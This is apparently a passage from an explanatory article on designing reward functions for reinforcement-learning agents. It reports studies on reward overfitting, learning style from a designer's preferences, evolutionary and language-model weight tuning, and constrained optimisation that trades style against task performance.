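When the food is nine steps away, the agent reaches it before becoming thirsty only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry. A designer who tested only the easier layout would miss this specification failure.

Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and chose numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time.

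A reward can also work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another, a problem Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They tested 5,196 reward functions with a value-based learner and ranked them by the share of training the agent spent not hungry. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. A reward that beat another at 0.99 had only about a 54% chance of beating it at 0.8.

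With one reward, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm avoided hunger for 232,055 steps over 5,000 episodes, but those trained with the A2C algorithm did so for only 107. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000 steps respectively. In the easier layouts, the best policy under each reward compared was the right one, so the gap is probably mostly due to a failure of optimisation.

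Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. They classed 15 of them (68%) as having overfitted, because an earlier attempt did clearly better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test may overstate the problem, since it gave earlier attempts several chances to beat the final one. It also left out the participant's own algorithm settings, so some of the final rewards may have been worse in general rather than overfitted.

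Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the true task and one to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then retune the second without changing how success is measured. When tuning by trial and error, the designer still has to choose the terms, the weights and the situations to test.

### Walking round two walls

Style is harder to tune because it may have no obvious score. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes an agent that had to get round two walls to reach a goal. When the reward depended only on reaching the goal quickly, the agent scraped along the walls. To get a more central, human-looking path, the researchers added a penalty for being near a wall. When the penalty's weight was too high, the agent took a wide detour or, in the worst case, went to the point farthest from the walls and never reached the goal.

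The researchers then tried learning the style reward from a designer's choices. The designer watches two clips of the agent and picks the one closer to the desired style, and a neural network learns to predict these choices. When training started from an agent that could already reach the goal, 50 comparisons were enough. The designer no longer had to describe the style in numbers, but the team still had to balance the style against the task, because at first the agent followed the style and failed to reach the goal.

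The team next made the style reward potential-based and found that the agent kept both the style and its task performance. Because this kind of shaping leaves the wall-hugging path optimal, the agent might have lost the style with longer training.

### Searching by evolution

An automatic search can try far more weights than a person can. In *Diverse Behavior Is What Game AI Needs*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2019) used an evolutionary search with a population of agents, each with its own neural network and reward weights. The program combines and randomly alters existing agents' networks and weights to produce new agents, trains them, and measures how they play. It then keeps the best agents and repeats the process.

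The search selects agents by how they play, so collecting a badly weighted bonus isn't enough for an agent to be selected. Shen and colleagues compared agents first by win rate and then by style. Without the win-rate criterion, a search for defensive play could favour an agent that ran away forever.

They tested the method in *Treacherous Water Online*, a commercial game, with a fragile wizard fighting a tougher opponent. For comparison, experienced game designers chose weights by hand for the same three reward terms. The style scores run from 0 to 1, and each result comes from 30 fights.

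| Intended style | Evolved: win rate | Evolved: aggression / defence | Hand-weighted: win rate | Hand-weighted: aggression / defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 100% | 0.96 / 0.03 | 23% | 0.89 / 0.14 |
| Mixed | 100% | 0.69 / 0.63 | 76% | 0.19 / 0.92 |
| Defensive | 100% | 0.05 / 0.99 | 63% | 0.16 / 0.94 |

The evolved aggressive agent was slightly more aggressive than the hand-weighted one and won every fight. The hand-weighted mixed agent was almost as defensive as the defensive agent, which suggests that the designers had trouble finding weights for an intermediate style.

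Better weights may not explain the whole difference. The evolved agents also inherited parts of successful networks, and training a whole population takes much more computing power than training one agent. The designer still has to supply the reward terms, find a way to measure each style, and decide which measure comes first.

### Asking a language model

Language models can also propose weights, using written feedback instead of random changes. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) at the games company Electronic Arts had OpenAI's o3 model tune the reward for a simulated racing car, so that it would finish laps quickly without leaving the track. After each round of training, o3 received the earlier weights and a summary of the results, and suggested new weights. A human expert also tuned the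 weights from the same summaries. The table gives the share of attempts in which the car completed a lap.

| Round | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | **93.6%** |
| 5 | **80.4%** | 26.0% |

The expert found better weights than the model, which found good ones sooner. The expert's collapse in the last round would not matter in practice, since a designer could keep the weights from round four. With only one expert and one sequence of attempts by each, the comparison can't establish which is generally better.

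In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write both the reward terms and their weights. They asked for an agent that would win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model used videos and driving data to pick the best agent, and a person commented on it before the next round.

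In three of ten runs, the final agent finished higher on average than GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman driver. All ten final agents stayed within set limits for collisions and leaving the track, but only three of ten did so when a language model's comments replaced a person's. Choosing the best agent was easier to automate. A second model agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, compared with 79% agreement among the judges themselves.

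Ma and colleagues also asked the system for one agent that raced in reverse and another that drifted as much as possible. In each case, a single run produced an agent that satisfied human evaluators, but the researchers could not say how close either agent was to the best possible performance.

The weights remained a weakness of the generated rewards. When Ma and colleagues adjusted them to match those of the most successful reward, the rewards became almost identical, so the language model had been proposing much the same terms each time. The researchers left better tuning of the weights as an open problem.

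Newer language models have surpassed the ones both projects used, so current systems may need less help. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier reward-writing systems often needed human feedback or extensive search, and splits a task into simpler stages to reduce this need. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) points out that the finished agent can't adapt to a particular opponent if the language model works only during training. The designer still has to describe the goal and judge whether the result matches it.

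### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

Deciding how much performance an agent may lose to a style is often easier than choosing the style's weight. The Microsoft team let the designer set a minimum task reward and had the training program adjust the style weight. The weight starts at its maximum and falls to zero as the task reward drops to the minimum. If the agent starts at 150 and the minimum is 110, a task reward of 130 gives half the maximum weight. The agent stayed near the walls when the minimum was 150, because it had no performance to give up, and moved further from them when the minimum was lower.

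A more general version of this approach is a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise the style return, subject to task return ≥ α × best known task return

Here α is a fraction between 0 and 1. In the corridor where the guard gets up after every blow, the best task return is 7.29, so with α = 0.85 the agent must earn at least 6.20. The most aggressive fixed plan allowed is to strike once and then leave, which earns 6.56, because striking twice earns only 5.90. No fixed weight could make striking once the single best policy. Lowering α to 0.8 would allow two blows.

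A training program usually can't list every policy like this, so it uses a *multiplier*, written λ, which is a task weight that changes during training. The agent learns from

style reward + λ × task reward

and the program regularly updates λ:

new λ = old λ − η × (task return − required return)

The step size η controls how fast λ changes, and λ can't fall below zero. Suppose η is 0.1. If the fighter strikes forever, its task return is 0 and λ rises by 0.62. If it walks straight out, λ falls by about 0.11. Since only the ratio between the two weights matters, raising λ has the same effect as lowering the style weight.

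It can still be hard to find the policy that strikes only once by adjusting the multiplier, because at any moment the agent is maximising an ordinary weighted sum. The agent could switch between striking forever and walking straight out, and meet the requirement only on average.

### Ten ways to stand

In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) used this approach to train a set of policies that do the same task in different ways. One policy learns from the task reward alone, and its return serves as the best known. Each of the others must earn at least α times that return, and gets a bonus for differing from the most similar policy in the set, as measured by average joint positions and speeds.

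With α = 0.9, a simulated two-legged walker learned ten ways to stand, including standing on both legs, balancing on either one, spreading its legs and stamping. Lowering α gradually increased the variety. When Zahavy and colleagues used a fixed weight instead, small changes to that weight made the policies jump from high variety with poor performance to low variety with good performance. Such jumps can happen when no weight selects the policies in the middle of the trade-off curve.

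The variety also helped when the researchers changed the walker's body or surroundings. They tried each policy ten times under the new conditions and kept the best. Under large changes, the best policy's reward was 1.5 to 2 times that of a single policy trained only on the original task. The designer still has to choose α and decide which differences count as variety, since a bonus based on joint positions may not reward differences that a player would notice.

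### Copying a style without losing the task

*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same constraint to robots that copy recorded movements. The robot first learns only the task, which gives an initial value for the best known return. The program raises this value whenever the robot achieves a higher return.

In one test, a robot arm had to reach a target while copying a recorded wavy movement. With α = 1, it took the direct route and ignored the recording. With α = 0.9, it copied part of the wave, and with α = 0.8 it copied all of it. In another test, a simulated humanoid copied movements recorded on flat ground. With equal fixed weights for task and style, it failed on stairs and stepping stones, but with the constraint it could cross both.

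On a real four-legged robot, the constrained policy used an average of 1,143 joules of mechanical energy, 14.5% less than the 1,337 joules used by a policy trained on the task alone. This is weak evidence because results for each policy typically varied by about 500 joules.

The constraint applies to average performance, which may not be what the designer cares about. With α = 0.9, a robot could fail completely in one episode out of ten if it did perfectly in the other nine. A fraction also makes sense only for positive returns. If a robot loses 1 point per second and its best return is −15, then α = 0.9 requires a return of −13.5, which is higher than its best. The designer would have to set the limit in seconds instead.

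### Choosing what to compare with

The result also depends on which policy sets the minimum. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations as the auxiliary term. Its method, EIPO, trains one policy on the task alone and another on the task plus the bonus. It requires the second to earn as much task reward as the first, which corresponds to α = 1. The second policy's reward is (1 + λ) × task reward + bonus, so a higher λ reduces the bonus's relative weight.

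Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games. On a randomly chosen game, it had a 65% chance of beating an agent trained on the task alone, while an agent with a fixed bonus weight had a 49% chance. EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating an agent whose bonus faded steadily. In most games λ rose during training, but in some it fell, which a fixed fading schedule can't reproduce. When they used a different exploration bonus, the gains were less consistent, possibly because the starting value and step size of λ needed retuning.

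A policy trained on the task alone is a poor baseline if the task is too hard to learn that way. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, instead required the agent to do at least as well at the task as one trained only on hand-written helper terms. Across 29 simulated robot tasks, their method had a 62% chance of beating the agent trained on the helper terms, while EIPO did not improve on that agent.

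Lee and colleagues also asked 12 graduate students to write helper terms for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two of the students accidentally rewarded the arm for moving away from it. On a scale where the benchmark's carefully designed reward scored 1, ordinary training on the students' rewards averaged 0.44 and the new method averaged 0.94. The new method did better with nine of the 12 rewards. Both this method and EIPO protect task performance but set no minimum for the auxiliary terms, so they are better suited to terms meant to help with the task than to terms meant to create a style.

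A designer can also reverse the constraint by maximising the task reward and limiting the style term. *ECO* (2026) does this for a walking humanoid, with an energy limit of 60 joules in place of an energy weight. The multiplier on the energy penalty starts at zero and grows while the robot exceeds the limit. The designer still has to choose the multiplier's step size, and a suitable limit may be hard to know in advance. When the researchers added further limits, they took the values from a robot they had already trained.
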